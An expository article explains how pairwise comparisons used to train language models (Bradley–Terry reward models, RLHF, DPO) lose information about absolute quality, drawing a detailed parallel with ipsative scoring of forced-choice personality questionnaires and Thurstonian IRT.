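# Relative and Absolute Judgments in Aligning AI with Human Evaluations

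## Comparing and rating as two ways to collect judgments

People who evaluate something can compare it with an alternative or rate it on its own. A wine judge makes a comparison, or relative judgment, by preferring one glass to another, and a rating, or absolute judgment, by giving a glass 85 points out of 100. The difference matters in artificial intelligence because companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human judgments of the models' answers. Most of those judgments are comparisons, which show which answer is better but not whether either is good. Much of the theory comes from psychologists, who met the same difficulty decades earlier in personality tests that make people choose between statements about themselves.

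Suppose a developer pays a labeller to compare a model's two answers to each of two prompts. In the first prompt, a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Both answers would work, and one is very good because it includes a warning that hot water shrinks wool. The labeller picks the plainer one, perhaps out of haste or a taste for short answers. In the second prompt, a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe. One answer is that it is safe at any dose, and the other is that it is safe at low doses. Both are wrong, since the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and the labeller picks the low-dose answer as the less harmful.

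A preference dataset stores both of these events in the same form, as a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. The record doesn't show that the stain answer was a good one that beat a better one, or that no pharmacist would accept the ibuprofen answer. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of the answers may be incorrect. Lambert adds that a model can still learn from such data. It can correctly learn that "safe at low doses" is better than "safe at any dose" and still be far from an acceptable answer.

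### One hidden utility, two readings

Both kinds of judgment can be understood as measurements of a single hidden quantity. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He supposed that each specimen produces some inner value in the observer. This value must fluctuate, because the same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. Thurstone defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve around the most common value. The observer judges A better than B when A's value is higher at that moment. Later psychologists call this inner value a utility. In their terms, a comparison records the sign of a noisy difference between two utilities.

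Repeated comparisons carry more information than a single one. In Thurstone's simplest case, the perceived values of all specimens fluctuate equally and independently, and the share of wins determines the distance between two specimens. If A wins 76% of the time, it lies above B by one standard deviation of that fluctuation. If A wins half the time, the two have the same scale value. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so Thurstone set it at whichever specimen was convenient.

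Thurstone also noticed that an observer in a generous mood may see more merit in both specimens at once. Comparing the specimens cancels this shift, which is an advantage of the method, but it also cancels whatever quality they have in common. Ulf Bockenholt concluded in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) that we cannot infer whether either of two items is attractive from knowing which one people judge more positively.

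A rating measures the same utility without a second item for comparison. Thresholds divide the range of utility into the scale's categories, and the labeller reports the category in which the item's utility falls. Anna Brown's 2010 dissertation on personality testing, *How Item Response Theory can solve problems of ipsative data*, explains how to model such ratings with item response theory, a family of statistical models that link people's answers to hidden traits. These models treat the categories as ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced and estimate the boundaries between them, whereas older scoring methods assume that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

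To illustrate the contrast with invented numbers, suppose zero is the point at which an answer becomes acceptable, and one labeller's thresholds on a five-point scale are −2.5, −1, 1 and 2.5. A stricter labeller's thresholds are each 0.8 higher. If we ignore noise in the ratings, the two prompts give the following results.

| Answer | Utility | Comparison | Rating by the first labeller | Rating by the stricter labeller |
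|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine stain, very good | +3 | loses | 5 | 4 |
| Wine stain, good | +2 | wins | 4 | 4 |
| Ibuprofen, "safe at low doses" | −2 | wins | 2 | 1 |
| Ibuprofen, "safe at any dose" | −3 | loses | 1 | 1 |

Only the ratings separate the good pair from the bad pair. But they depend on where each labeller draws the lines, and the stricter labeller gives both answers to each prompt the same rating. Brown cites research suggesting that people interpret a scale's categories differently, and adds that some avoid the extremes while others tend to agree with whatever statement they see.

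AI developers mostly use a close relative of Thurstone's model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score r and sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

With the scores in the table, the very good stain answer should beat the good one with probability 1/(1 + exp(2 − 3)), about 73%. The low-dose ibuprofen answer should beat the any-dose answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3 − (−2))), also about 73%. The probabilities are the same because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, which is 1 in both cases. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

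On this account, the plainer stain answer had a 27% chance of winning. The formula does not distinguish a mistake from a real preference, and often people can't either. This did not trouble Thurstone. *Three Psychophysical Laws*, written in the same period, explains that the proportions in the law are not proportions of "correct" judgments, since qualities such as excellence have no objective criterion of correctness. Christiano and colleagues did allow for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some errors however large the gap between two items. Disagreement is common in practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the labellers whose judgments were used for training agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

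The hidden utility is an assumption. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the idea that all preferences are measurable back to Jeremy Bentham and earlier, and object that real preferences drift over time. That objection applies to ratings as much as to comparisons. The utility is still the most convenient way to describe both methods, as long as nobody assumes it already exists in the labeller's mind.

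### How comparisons train a model

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the Bradley–Terry formula to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. A person watched two video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network called the reward model learned to score behaviour so that the formula predicted the person's choices. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, adjusted the program's policy (its way of acting) to raise the predicted score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

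Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that labellers had written. Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned version. The labellers also rated answers for overall quality from 1 to 7, but the researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings. Adding a constant to every score would not have changed the reward model's training objective, so the researchers had to choose the zero point themselves. They set it so that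 the labellers' example answers scored zero on average.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the separate reward model. It starts from a known result: for any reward function, a formula gives the policy that earns the most reward under the penalty for straying. Solving that formula for the reward gives

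r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π the trained policy, π₀ the policy before training, and β the strength of the penalty. Z(x) takes a lot of computation, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The resulting objective trains the language model directly on the pairs. Each update makes the winner more probable and the loser less so, with the largest changes when the model currently orders the pair wrongly. DPO has one fewer stage than RLHF but depends just as heavily on comparisons, and the cancellation that saves computation also hides the quality common to both answers.

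Developers settled on comparisons mainly for consistency. Christiano and colleagues report from experience that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. Their published experiment on the question used a simulated judge with access to the true reward, so it could not test human consistency. In that experiment, a reward model that learned from comparisons did much better on the robot tasks than one that learned from the true scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in size. On Atari games, neither consistently outperformed the other.

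Speed was another reason to use comparisons, as the contractors in that study answered a typical query in three to five seconds. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. These are reasons to collect judgments rather than written answers, and would support ratings equally well. Comparisons also have a mathematical advantage over ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that pairs are simple and fit naturally into probabilistic models of choice, and that the usual training objective needs no absolute labels. A developer who collects pairs doesn't have to get forty labellers to agree on what a 4 means. According to Lambert, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone still trains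 on pairs with a chosen and a rejected answer and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

### Relative, ordinal and ipsative

Writers on this subject often run together three distinctions that cut across each other.

A judgment is relative if the judge compares the item with another item, and absolute if the judge compares it with a scale or standard. A relative judgment can still use a numbered scale, as when a manager rates how an employee compares with colleagues. *Is It All Relative?*, an article on how people judge each other, distinguishes such comparative ratings from absolute ratings, whose scales do not explicitly refer to other people.

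Ordinal data give an order, and cardinal data also give the size of the differences. Absolute judgments can be only ordinal, and relative judgments can include information about size. A star rating is absolute, but the gap between two stars and three need not equal the gap between four and five. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people recorded how much better one clip was than another, as any value between 0 and 1. These relative judgments include size but don't show how good either clip is, and the paper remarks that the better clip "may not be perfect". Early work on Anthropic's Claude collected comparisons on an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced these to a win or loss before they trained the reward model.

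*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) holds that pairwise data fix the order of answers but not the zero point, the scale or the distances between them. Thurstone's method and the Bradley–Terry model add distances, though not a zero point, by combining the frequency of wins over many judgments with an assumption about the shape of the noise. Without that assumption, a 73% win rate shows that one answer tends to win but doesn't determine the distance between the two.

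Psychologists use the remaining pair of terms, ipsative and normative, to describe scores. An ipsative score shows how a person's traits compare with each other, for example that someone is more careful than sociable. A normative score compares the person with a population, for example as more careful than 70% of adults, and so allows comparison between people. "Normative" here does not refer to what people ought to do. Forced-choice questionnaires, in which respondents must choose between statements or rank them, produce ipsative scores under traditional scoring because every respondent receives the same total number of points. As Brown describes, two people whose traits fall in the same order can therefore receive the same profile even if one is high on every trait and the other is low on every trait.

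A normative score is absolute only in that, unlike an ipsative score, it does not depend on the person's other traits. It still depends on the population, so the same person would rank higher among careless people and lower among careful ones. A criterion standard is a requirement that does not change with other people's performance, such as the pass mark of a driving test or the rule that an answer about warfarin and ibuprofen must warn of bleeding. Where such a requirement is easy to check, as with a mathematical answer or a test of computer code, developers can train on correctness. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer.

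The results for InstructGPT show that a model can win most comparisons and still regularly fail to meet a criterion. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also checked tasks, such as summarising, in which an answer should contain only information from the supplied text. On these tasks, the InstructGPT models made something up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Even a higher win rate against GPT-3 would not have shown how often the InstructGPT models made things up.

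### Questionnaires and preference data side by side

Forced-choice personality questionnaires resemble the preference data used to train reward models. In these questionnaires, a respondent reads a block of statements, such as "I am careful over detail" and "I enjoy working with others", and picks the one that fits best. Under Thurstone's account, which also covers this choice, each statement has a utility for the respondent that depends on the trait it measures, and the respondent picks the statement with the highest utility at that moment. In preference data, the labeller picks the best of the candidate answers to a prompt.

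A person's trait profile therefore corresponds to the set of answers to one prompt, and the person's overall level to the overall quality of those answers. Someone high on every trait and someone low on every trait can make identical choices in every block. Similarly, a prompt with several excellent answers and a prompt with several dangerous ones can yield identical rankings. The wine stain and ibuprofen prompts have the same ranking but differ in the overall quality of their answers.

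The parallel is limited because test-takers describe themselves, whereas labellers judge something else. Job applicants know a lot about themselves but have a strong reason not to be fully truthful. Labellers usually gain nothing from preferring one answer to another, but they may know too little to judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that they may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. "Level" also has a different meaning in the two settings, since a high level is good in an answer, but being high on every trait a questionnaire can measure does not make someone a better person.

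The two kinds of data also differ in structure. The workplace questionnaire that prompted Brown's research measures the same 32 traits across 104 blocks of four statements, so each trait appears many times alongside different ones. The answers to a prompt have no such built-in repetition, so a reward model has to connect prompts through whatever similarities it has learned. Psychologists' proofs that comparisons preserve differences but lose absolute levels also apply to reward models, because they depend only on subtracting one value from another, but their findings about honesty and motive need separate evidence before anyone applies them to labellers.

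## How forced-choice scoring removes a person's overall level

Test developers have traditionally scored forced-choice questionnaires by counting. Each statement belongs to one trait, and picking a statement adds a point to its trait. In longer blocks, the points depend on rank. As Brown describes, the top statement in a block of four earns its trait 3 points, and the others earn 2, 1 and 0. If respondents mark only "most like me" and "least like me", those statements earn 2 points and 0, and the two unmarked statements earn 1 each. The scorer then adds up the points for each trait.

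Every block is therefore worth a fixed number of points, whatever the respondent chooses. A questionnaire with 32 blocks of the most-and-least kind always yields 32 × 4 = 128 points. Respondents differ only in how they divide the points among the traits, so nobody can gain a point on one trait without losing one on another.

Suppose a questionnaire measures carefulness, sociability and calmness with six pairs of statements, two for each combination of two traits. Ana is above average on all three traits, and Ben is below average on all three. The table gives their levels in standard deviations from the population average. For simplicity, assume that all statements are equally good indicators of their traits and that each person always picks the statement for the trait on which their level is higher.

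| Trait | Ana's level | Ben's level | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carefulness | +2.0 | −1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sociability | +1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Calmness | +1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +4.5 | −4.5 | 6 | 6 |

Ana gets no points for calmness, even though she is calmer than about 84% of people. Ben gets the maximum score for carefulness, despite being less careful than about 84% of people. Because Ana is exactly three units above Ben on every trait, they would have the same chance of producing any given set of answers even if their choices were noisy, so adding more blocks of this kind would not distinguish them.

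Psychologists knew this early on. Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon's *Study of Values* measures six values against each other, and they warned in its manual that the strongest value of a generally apathetic person may be weaker than the weakest value of someone who holds all six strongly. Clemans (1966) quotes the warning and works out its consequences in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*. In one example, he invents scores for ten students on four measures, then makes them ipsative by adding a constant to each student's scores so that they total 100. On the first measure, one student's 58 becomes 23.5 and another's 50 becomes 29.2, which reverses their order. The 58 is below the first student's own average because that student did even better on two other measures.

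All ten students in the example start with the same score on the fourth measure, yet after the conversion their scores vary more on it than on any other measure. A student's converted score on it depends entirely on the other three measures, and is high when those are low. *Ipsative and Normative Scales in Adjectival Measurement of Personality* describes the same effect in real scales, which measure both the trait and the rejection of the alternatives.

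### What a fixed total does to correlations

The fixed total also determines how the scores correlate, on average, across people. Take a questionnaire with T traits whose scores all have the same variance, v. Everyone has the same total, so the variance of the total is zero. But the variance of a total is also the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of each score with every other score. If c is the average covariance,

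Tv + T(T − 1)c = 0, and so c/v = −1/(T − 1).

The ratio c/v is the average correlation. With two traits it is −1, because a point for one is always a point lost for the other. With four traits it is −0.33, and with 30 it is −0.03. Clemans proves that when the original traits all correlate equally with each other, every pair of ipsative scores correlates at exactly −1/(T − 1). This holds whether the original correlation was zero or strongly positive, so a researcher who had only the ipsative scores could not tell which it was.

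Brown shows the effect in a real test, the Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire, which measures 16 traits relevant to sales and customer service. A sample of 610 people, about half of them job applicants, rated the four statements in each block and then marked the ones most and least like them. The scales' average correlation with each other was 0.22 when scored from the ratings and −0.07 when scored from the choices, matching the formula's value of −1/15.

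Brown looked for broader dimensions behind the 16 scales and found four in the ratings, which she labels conscientiousness, dominance, agreeableness, and adaptability and dynamism. In the ipsative scores she found only two, each contrasting one group of traits with another. On the first, people who scored high on planning and attention to detail scored low on sociability. Ipsative scoring alone can produce such a contrast, so this result doesn't show that careful people are less sociable.

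Ipsative scoring also distorts predictions. Clemans proves that the covariances between a full set of ipsative scores and any outside measure must add up to zero. If some traits appear to predict good job performance, others must appear to predict bad performance, even if all of them actually help. In his example, six tests of ability and knowledge are used to predict the college grades of 129 students at the University of Washington. The test of mechanical knowledge was almost unrelated to grades, with a correlation of −0.02, but in ipsative form its correlation was −0.37. That test had little in common with most of the others, so a high ipsative score on it mainly meant low scores on the other tests.

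The best combination of the six original scores correlated with grades at 0.59, and the best combination of the six ipsative scores at 0.47. The original social studies score alone correlated at 0.53, higher than all six ipsative scores combined. Ability tests are an unfavourable case for ipsative scoring, because students who do well on one tend to do well on others, and their overall level strongly affects their grades. Personality traits overlap less, which is the basis of the main defence of ipsative scores.

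### Whether measuring more traits solves the problem

Baron (1996), in *Strengths and Limitations of Ipsative Measurement*, accepts that standard analyses are inappropriate when a test has few scales or scales with strong positive correlations, but argues that ipsative data work well with about 30 scales and low correlations. As Brown summarises the reasoning, if 30 traits are independent, fewer than one person in 100 million will be above average on all of them or below average on all. Most people's highs and lows roughly cancel, so their average across the traits is close to the population average. A scoring method that treats everyone's average as equal therefore does little harm.

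An idealised calculation can test this argument. Assume that we know everyone's true scores without error, that each trait has a variance of 1, and that every pair of traits has the same correlation, ρ. We make the scores ipsative by subtracting each person's own average from that person's scores. The variance of people's averages is

M = [1 + (T − 1)ρ]/T.

The covariance between a true score and its ipsative version is 1 − M, and the variance of the ipsative version is also 1 − M. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of √(1 − M), which simplifies to

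r = √[(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/T)].

Clemans derived the same formula. It gives the following correlations between ipsative and true scores.

| Number of traits | Independent traits (ρ = 0) | Moderately correlated traits (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Baron's argument works when traits are independent. With 30 traits, people's averages have a standard deviation of only 0.18, so removing those averages changes little. If the traits correlate at 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.57, because someone who is high on one trait tends to be high on the rest. At that correlation, r never rises above √0.7, or about 0.84, however many traits a developer adds. The figure of one in 100 million also depends on independence. If 30 normally distributed traits all correlate at 0.3, about one person in a hundred is on the same side of the average on every trait.

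An earlier simulation, which Schulte, Holling and Bürkner describe in the study discussed below, made scores ipsative in the same way and obtained nearly the same values. With 30 traits, the correlations were 0.98 when the traits were uncorrelated and 0.82 when the traits correlated at 0.3. With 12 traits, they were 0.96 and 0.81, so going from 12 traits to 30 hardly helped.

Which column of the table applies depends on the test. In Brown's sample the ratings correlated at 0.22 on average, and people's average scores across the 16 traits had a standard deviation of 0.51, close to the 0.52 that the formula for M gives. Some of that correlation could come from people who agree with every statement, rather than from overlap between the traits, and Brown suspects that some respondents overrated themselves. But unless such biases account for nearly all of the correlation, even a test with dozens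 of traits removes real differences in level.

The argument also concerns how common people like Ana and Ben are, and doesn't help tell them apart. If some candidates in a hiring pool are stronger in every respect, the company most wants to find them, but their ipsative scores don't reveal them. The answers to a single prompt in preference data probably pose the same problem, because one model often writes all of them, and if it handles the prompt badly, they are all likely to be bad.

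### Simulated questionnaires with up to 30 traits

Real questionnaires add measurement error, which the calculation leaves out. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, simulated respondents whose true trait levels they knew. These respondents ranked statements in blocks of three, with nine blocks per trait, on questionnaires that measured between 5 and 30 traits. Depending on the condition, the statements were either unusually good indicators of their traits or as good as those in the NEO-PI-R, a widely used personality questionnaire that measures 30 traits by ratings.

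Measuring more traits did improve the classical scores in some respects. Schulte and colleagues explain why using the example of a person who is extremely high on one trait and nearly as high on a second. If a questionnaire measures only those two traits, the person rejects every statement for the second and gets a very low score on it. If it measures 30 traits, the person chooses the second trait's statements in most comparisons with the other traits, so the score is more realistic. The distortion in the correlations between traits also shrank sharply as the number of traits rose from 5 to 10, to about 0.1 or less.

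Adding traits did not recover respondents' overall level. When all statements were keyed the same way, so that agreement always signalled more of the trait, every simulated respondent had the same average score, whether there were 5 traits or 30. Individual scores were also imprecise. With 30 traits, 1,000 respondents and statements of realistic quality, the typical error was 0.67 standard deviations. By the usual 95% interval, a person exactly average on a trait could receive a score anywhere from about the 10th to the 90th percentile. Schulte and colleagues conclude that classical scores do not meet accepted standards of precision under such conditions.

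These results may make the classical method look more accurate than it is. Realistic correlations between traits did not affect its accuracy, although the formula suggests they should reduce it. This is probably because the correlations came from the NEO-PI-R, where some are negative, such as those between anxiety and most desirable traits. Schulte and colleagues did not simulate traits that all correlate positively, but they expected that such traits would lower precision further.

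Simulations that favour ipsative scores have tended to assume better statements. In one, the scores shared 92% of their variance with the true levels with 32 uncorrelated traits, and 79% with seven traits. Its statements for the same trait correlated at 0.9, which Schulte and colleagues suspect helps explain the good results. Statements that similar would have to be near-paraphrases, which would make it hard to measure a trait as broad as conscientiousness.

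### How ipsative real questionnaires are

The total is constant only if all the statements are keyed in the same direction. Suppose a pair sets "I am careful over detail" against "I lose my temper easily", which is negatively keyed for calmness. In the scoring scheme that Schulte and colleagues use, a respondent who picks the first statement gets a point for carefulness and a point for calmness, and one who picks the second gets neither. Ana would pick the first and Ben the second, so their totals would differ. In the simulations, classical scores from questionnaires with such pairs recovered people's average levels well. However, Frick, Brown and Wetzel (2021) found in *Investigating the Normativity of Trait Estimates From Multidimensional Forced-Choice Data* that classical scoring did not yield normative scores even from pairs with opposite keying, whereas Thurstonian IRT, a statistical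 model of the choices, did.

But a job applicant can easily see which of the two statements an employer would prefer. Developers who want to prevent faking therefore try to put equally desirable statements in each block, which brings the ipsative problem back.

*It's All Relative* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) measures how ipsative forced-choice tests are in practice, using a meta-analysis of 49 independent samples with matching forced-choice and rating measures. It compares the correlations between traits in the two formats, since ipsative scoring lowers them. The forced-choice correlations were meaningfully lower, but the extent varied considerably, and most of the tests were only partially ipsative. The Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire is therefore an extreme case, because its classical scores have a fixed total.

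Blocks of equally desirable statements were more likely to produce ipsative scores. Scoring by adding up points also had stronger ipsative effects than using item response models. These models removed the problem completely only when some blocks contained statements of unequal desirability.

More ipsative tests had lower construct validity, meaning weaker evidence that their scales measure the intended traits. Faking also raised their average scores less. An employer choosing between applicants needs scores that are both comparable between people and hard to fake, but Chawota and colleagues found that designs that improve one of these qualities tend to weaken the other.

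### Questions that ipsative scores answer well

Some uses of a personality test need only a person's relative strengths, as when a careers adviser wants to know whether a client is more careful than sociable. Van Geert, Orhon and colleagues (2016), in *Study Protocol on Intentional Distortion in Personality Assessment*, note that ipsative scores can be used for this. Ipsative scores also allow a limited comparison between people. They can show that carefulness stands out more among Ana's traits than among Cara's, but not that Ana is more careful than Cara.

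Even a ranking of one person's traits can mislead. If the carefulness statements are more attractive than the sociability statements, most respondents will earn more points for carefulness. Clemans shows that subtracting the population's average score on each scale corrects for this, but no later adjustment can correct for unequal spreads in the underlying scales. After the correction, "more careful than sociable" means that the person stands higher in the population on carefulness than on sociability, so the result still depends on a norm group.

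Brown's sample suggests that classical scores preserve the order of a person's traits fairly well. For each of the 610 people, she correlated the 16 scores from the ratings with the 16 from the choices. The median correlation was 0.81, although for a few people the two profiles were almost unrelated. The average of the choice-based profile hardly varied from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.51 for the ratings.

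Choices can also reveal differences that don't show up in ratings. One job applicant in the sample tended to use the middle of the rating scale, so their profile was nearly flat. When the applicant had to choose among statements, those about analysis, original ideas and drive for results ranked above the others.

According to Clemans, ipsative scores predict an outcome as well as the original scores do only if the weights in the best prediction from the original scores add up to zero. This would hold for an outcome that depended only on whether someone is more careful than sociable, perhaps a preference for archive work over sales. It does not hold for performance in a job that rewards both traits. To deal with this, the publisher of the Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire adds the rating scores and forced-choice scores together, so that the ratings provide the level and the choices provide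 extra information about the order. Brown reports that the combined scores predict performance at work better than the ratings do alone.

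## Recovering trait levels from forced-choice answers

Classical scoring turns each choice directly into points. In 2011 the psychologists Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published a method that instead uses a model of how people choose to estimate the trait levels that best explain a person's answers. The model, Thurstonian IRT, uses the hidden utilities that Thurstone proposed. Its trait scores can add up to different totals for different people, so it can in principle produce normative scores from forced-choice answers. Whether it does so in practice depends mostly on which statements a test developer puts in the same block.

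### From traits to choices

Take a pair of statements, one about carefulness and one about calmness. In the model, the carefulness statement has a utility for the respondent of

u₁ = μ₁ + λ₁η₁ + ε₁,

and the calmness statement has a utility of u₂ = μ₂ + λ₂η₂ + ε₂. The symbols have the following meanings.

- η₁ (eta) is the respondent's level of carefulness, in standard deviations from the population average.
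- λ₁ (lambda) is the statement's loading, which gives the strength of the link between the trait and the utility. It is positive if agreement signals more of the trait and negative if agreement signals less.
- μ₁ (mu) is the statement's average utility across people, which is high for a statement that almost everyone finds fitting.
- ε₁ (epsilon) is noise, meaning everything else that affects the utility. It follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of ψ₁² (psi squared). On the usual standardised scale, ψ₁² = 1 − λ₁², so a statement with a stronger loading has less noise.

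The respondent picks the carefulness statement if u₁ − u₂ is positive. The noise in this difference is also normal, with a variance of ψ₁² + ψ₂², so the chance of picking the carefulness statement is

P = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂ + λ₁η₁ − λ₂η₂) / √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²)].

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

Larger blocks work the same way, because ranking three statements settles the order of three pairs and ranking four settles six. People seem to answer in roughly this way, by comparing pairs. Schulte and colleagues cite a study in which respondents thought aloud while answering blocks of three and reported comparing all the pairs. But according to Frick and colleagues, some respondents in that study only judged each statement on its own.

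To score a test, researchers first use many people's answers to estimate the loadings, the average utilities and the correlations between traits. They then look for the trait levels that best fit each person's choices. Here they also assume that trait levels in the population follow a normal distribution, in which extreme levels are rare.

### Where information about level comes from

Suppose Dora is one standard deviation above average on both carefulness and calmness, and Emil is one below average on both. They choose between a carefulness statement and a calmness statement that have equal average utilities and both load at 0.8. The top of the fraction is 0.8 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 for Dora and 0.8 × (−1) − 0.8 × (−1) = 0 for Emil. Both pick the carefulness statement half the time, so we couldn't tell them apart however many such pairs they answered.

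Replacing the calmness statement with "I lose my temper easily", which is negatively keyed and has a loading of −0.8, changes the top of Dora's fraction to 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The bottom is √(0.36 + 0.36), or about 0.85, so her chance of picking the carefulness statement is Φ(1.89), about 97%. Emil's chance is about 3%, so a single answer is now nearly enough to tell them apart.

Fisher information generalises this example. It measures how strongly the probabilities of a person's answers respond to a small change in some unknown quantity. If the quantity can change without affecting those probabilities, the information is zero and the answers cannot reveal it. Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, applies this to a pair of traits by writing their levels as m + d/2 and m − d/2, where m is the person's average on the two traits and d is the difference between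 them. The part of the formula that depends on the traits then becomes

λ₁η₁ − λ₂η₂ = (λ₁ − λ₂)m + (λ₁ + λ₂)d/2.

With equal loadings, λ₁ − λ₂ is zero and the average drops out. The sum of the two traits is just twice the average, so it drops out too. If we could observe the exact difference between the utilities, the information about each quantity would be

I(m) = (λ₁ − λ₂)² / (2 − λ₁² − λ₂²),

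I(d) = (λ₁ + λ₂)² / [4(2 − λ₁² − λ₂²)].

A real answer shows only which utility is higher, so it contains less information than this. The table applies the formulas to four kinds of pair, again with equal average utilities.

| Loadings (carefulness, calmness) | Dora picks carefulness | Emil picks carefulness | Information about the average | Information about the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
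| 0.8 and 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | 97% | 3% | 3.56 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 61% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 75% | 25% | 0.47 | 0.12 |

Pairs with the same keying measure differences between traits, while pairs with opposite keying measure their level. Unequal loadings also give some information about level, but it would take about 44 pairs with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 to learn as much about Dora's average as one pair with opposite keying provides.

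A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Unequal loadings within each pair don't identify a person's level unless loadings also vary among the statements for each trait, a condition that Frick and colleagues built into their simulations. If every carefulness statement loads at 0.8 and every calmness statement at 0.4, someone one unit higher than Emil on carefulness and two units higher on calmness makes the same choices as Emil, because both utilities in each pair are 0.8 higher.

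Bürkner also finds that, under some symmetry assumptions, the best design has half of the pairs with the same keying and half with opposite keying, with all loadings as strong as possible. In an example with five traits, 20 pairs and loadings of up to 0.8, this design gives a standard error of 0.37 on each trait, compared with 0.73 for the best design with only same-keyed pairs.

### What the population assumption adds

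The model estimates a person's level even when the answers contain no information about it. Suppose the answers to a long series of pairs with equal loadings show that someone's carefulness is two standard deviations above their calmness. The person could be at +2 and 0, at 0 and −2, or at any other two levels with the same gap. If both traits are normally distributed around zero in the population, the most probable combination is +1 and −1, which the model returns as its estimate. For the same reason, it places both Dora and Emil at zero on both traits.

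With more than two traits, the correlations between them can help estimate a person's overall level. For example, if carefulness correlates positively with both calmness and sociability, which do not correlate with each other, someone whose carefulness is higher than their other two traits is somewhat more likely to be above average overall. This is a reasonable guess, but it relies on what is typical of the population. Two people with the same differences between their traits would still get the same estimate, even if one was far above the other on all of them.

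The information from the answers adds to the information from the population, so we can calculate how much the answers contribute. If carefulness and calmness are independent, people's averages on the two have a standard deviation of 0.71, which is our uncertainty about a person before the test. If we could observe the exact differences in utility, ten pairs with loadings of 0.8 and −0.8 would reduce this uncertainty to 0.16. Ten pairs with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, with the stronger loading alternating between the traits, would reduce it only to 0.60, and most of the estimate would still come from the population.

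### How accurate the scores are in simulations

Researchers can't observe a real person's true trait levels, so they test the model on simulated respondents. Frick and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 respondents in each of 162 conditions. The questionnaires measured five or 15 traits with blocks of two, three or four statements. None, half or two-thirds of the comparisons had opposite keying. The loadings were strong, between 0.65 and 0.95 in absolute value. The same respondents also answered the statements as true or false and on a five-point scale.

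The table shows the reliability of the scores, defined here as the squared correlation between true and estimated trait levels. Frick and colleagues consider values above 0.80 acceptable and values above 0.90 good.

| Format and scoring | 5 traits, same keying | 5 traits, half opposite keying | 15 traits, same keying | 15 traits, half opposite keying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, classical scoring | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
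| Forced choice, Thurstonian IRT | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| True or false | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Five-point ratings | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Keying affected the errors more than the scoring method did, and the errors followed the pattern that Fisher information predicts. With five traits, the average error in the sum of two traits was 0.82 with the same keying and 0.40 when half of the comparisons had opposite keying. The average error in the difference between two traits hardly changed, from 0.36 to 0.39.

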